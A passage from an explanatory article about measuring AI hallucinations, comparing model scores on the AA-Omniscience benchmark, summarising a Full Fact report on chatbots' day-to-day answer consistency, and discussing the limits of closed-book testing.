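so Fable 5.1 is better only for someone who thinks an error costs less than about half of what a right answer is worth. (Rounding in the published figures puts the tie anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.65.)

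The totals don't show whether Carbon is better at recognizing its errors or whether Fable 5.1 could do the same if it answered less. To match Carbon, Fable 5.1 would have to withhold about 27 of its 90 answers, including roughly 17 wrong ones. If it chose the 27 at random, only 6 or 7 would be wrong. Fable 5.1 would need a good confidence signal to choose them, and nobody has published one for it.

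Claude Opus 5.5 comes second, with a net score of 48. It isn't among the top three for accuracy, so its accuracy at maximum effort is at most 66%, which means it is wrong on at most about 18% of the questions. It probably makes somewhat fewer errors than Fable 5.1 while answering slightly fewer questions correctly.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, which is very low for questions this hard. But its net score isn't among the top three either, and with so few errors, its accuracy is nearly the same as its net score. This means it got fewer than half of the questions right and declined, or only partly answered, nearly all of the rest. Carbon attempts many more questions and makes only slightly more errors, so it is the better model unless errors are extremely harmful.

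Some of the questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, and models that did well on one set did well on the other.

### Asking chatbots the same question every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looks at the chatbots people use. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they checked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged whether the answers were accurate and up to date, stayed the same over time, made their sources and uncertainty clear, and treated civic topics fairly.

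Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The failures were mostly of kinds that AA-Omniscience doesn't measure:

- Some chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as current.
- Several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it.
- They were inconsistent about naming their sources.
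- In a handful of cases, answers to the same question changed markedly, and one model abandoned an answer that had made sense.

An answer that changes from day to day is a sign of uncertainty, even if each version sounds sure. Suppose a chatbot has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly each time, independently. If it is asked once a day for a week, it has a 30% chance of being wrong at least once (1 − 0.95⁷). Someone who asks only on a day when it is wrong can't see that the answer changes. A consistency check would catch some of these errors but requires generating a second answer. Answers may also change for reasons outside the model, for instance if a chatbot finds different web pages on different days.

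More abstention would not fix the error about the United Kingdom either, because a model can know all the relevant facts and still mislead by leaving one out. The right response is to say which nation a rule applies to, or to ask where the user lives.

Full Fact's questions are few and mostly British, so they can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes in general. They also can't show a trend, because this is the first report in the series. Repeating the same questions on later models would reveal any trend.

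### What closed-book questions leave out

AA-Omniscience is a *closed-book* test, meaning that models have to answer from memory. Many users have web search, which halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard. With search, a model that declines a closed-book question might look up the answer instead, so the user may still get one after a few more seconds. A model that guesses confidently might not search at all. The closed-book results don't show how often either happens.

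A model's stored knowledge still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP". A model with knowledge of the field will search for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model without it might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages.

The questions are also much harder than those people usually ask, so a 22% error rate on them doesn't mean Fable 5.1 gets 22% of ordinary questions wrong. The test is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a user will experience.

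Results on short questions are also weak evidence about longer work. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test with 120 legal tasks, such as drafting a memo from case documents. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, but work that omits something required also gets none. A model that can't establish a required fact therefore has no incentive to leave a gap rather than invent something.

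Another test in the company's main index, AA-Briefcase, gives AI agents business projects and lets them abandon a task they judge impossible, but not "to escape difficulty." An agent that follows this rule will keep working on a task it is likely to get wrong, so how readily a model declines trivia questions may be a poor guide to how it behaves on this test.
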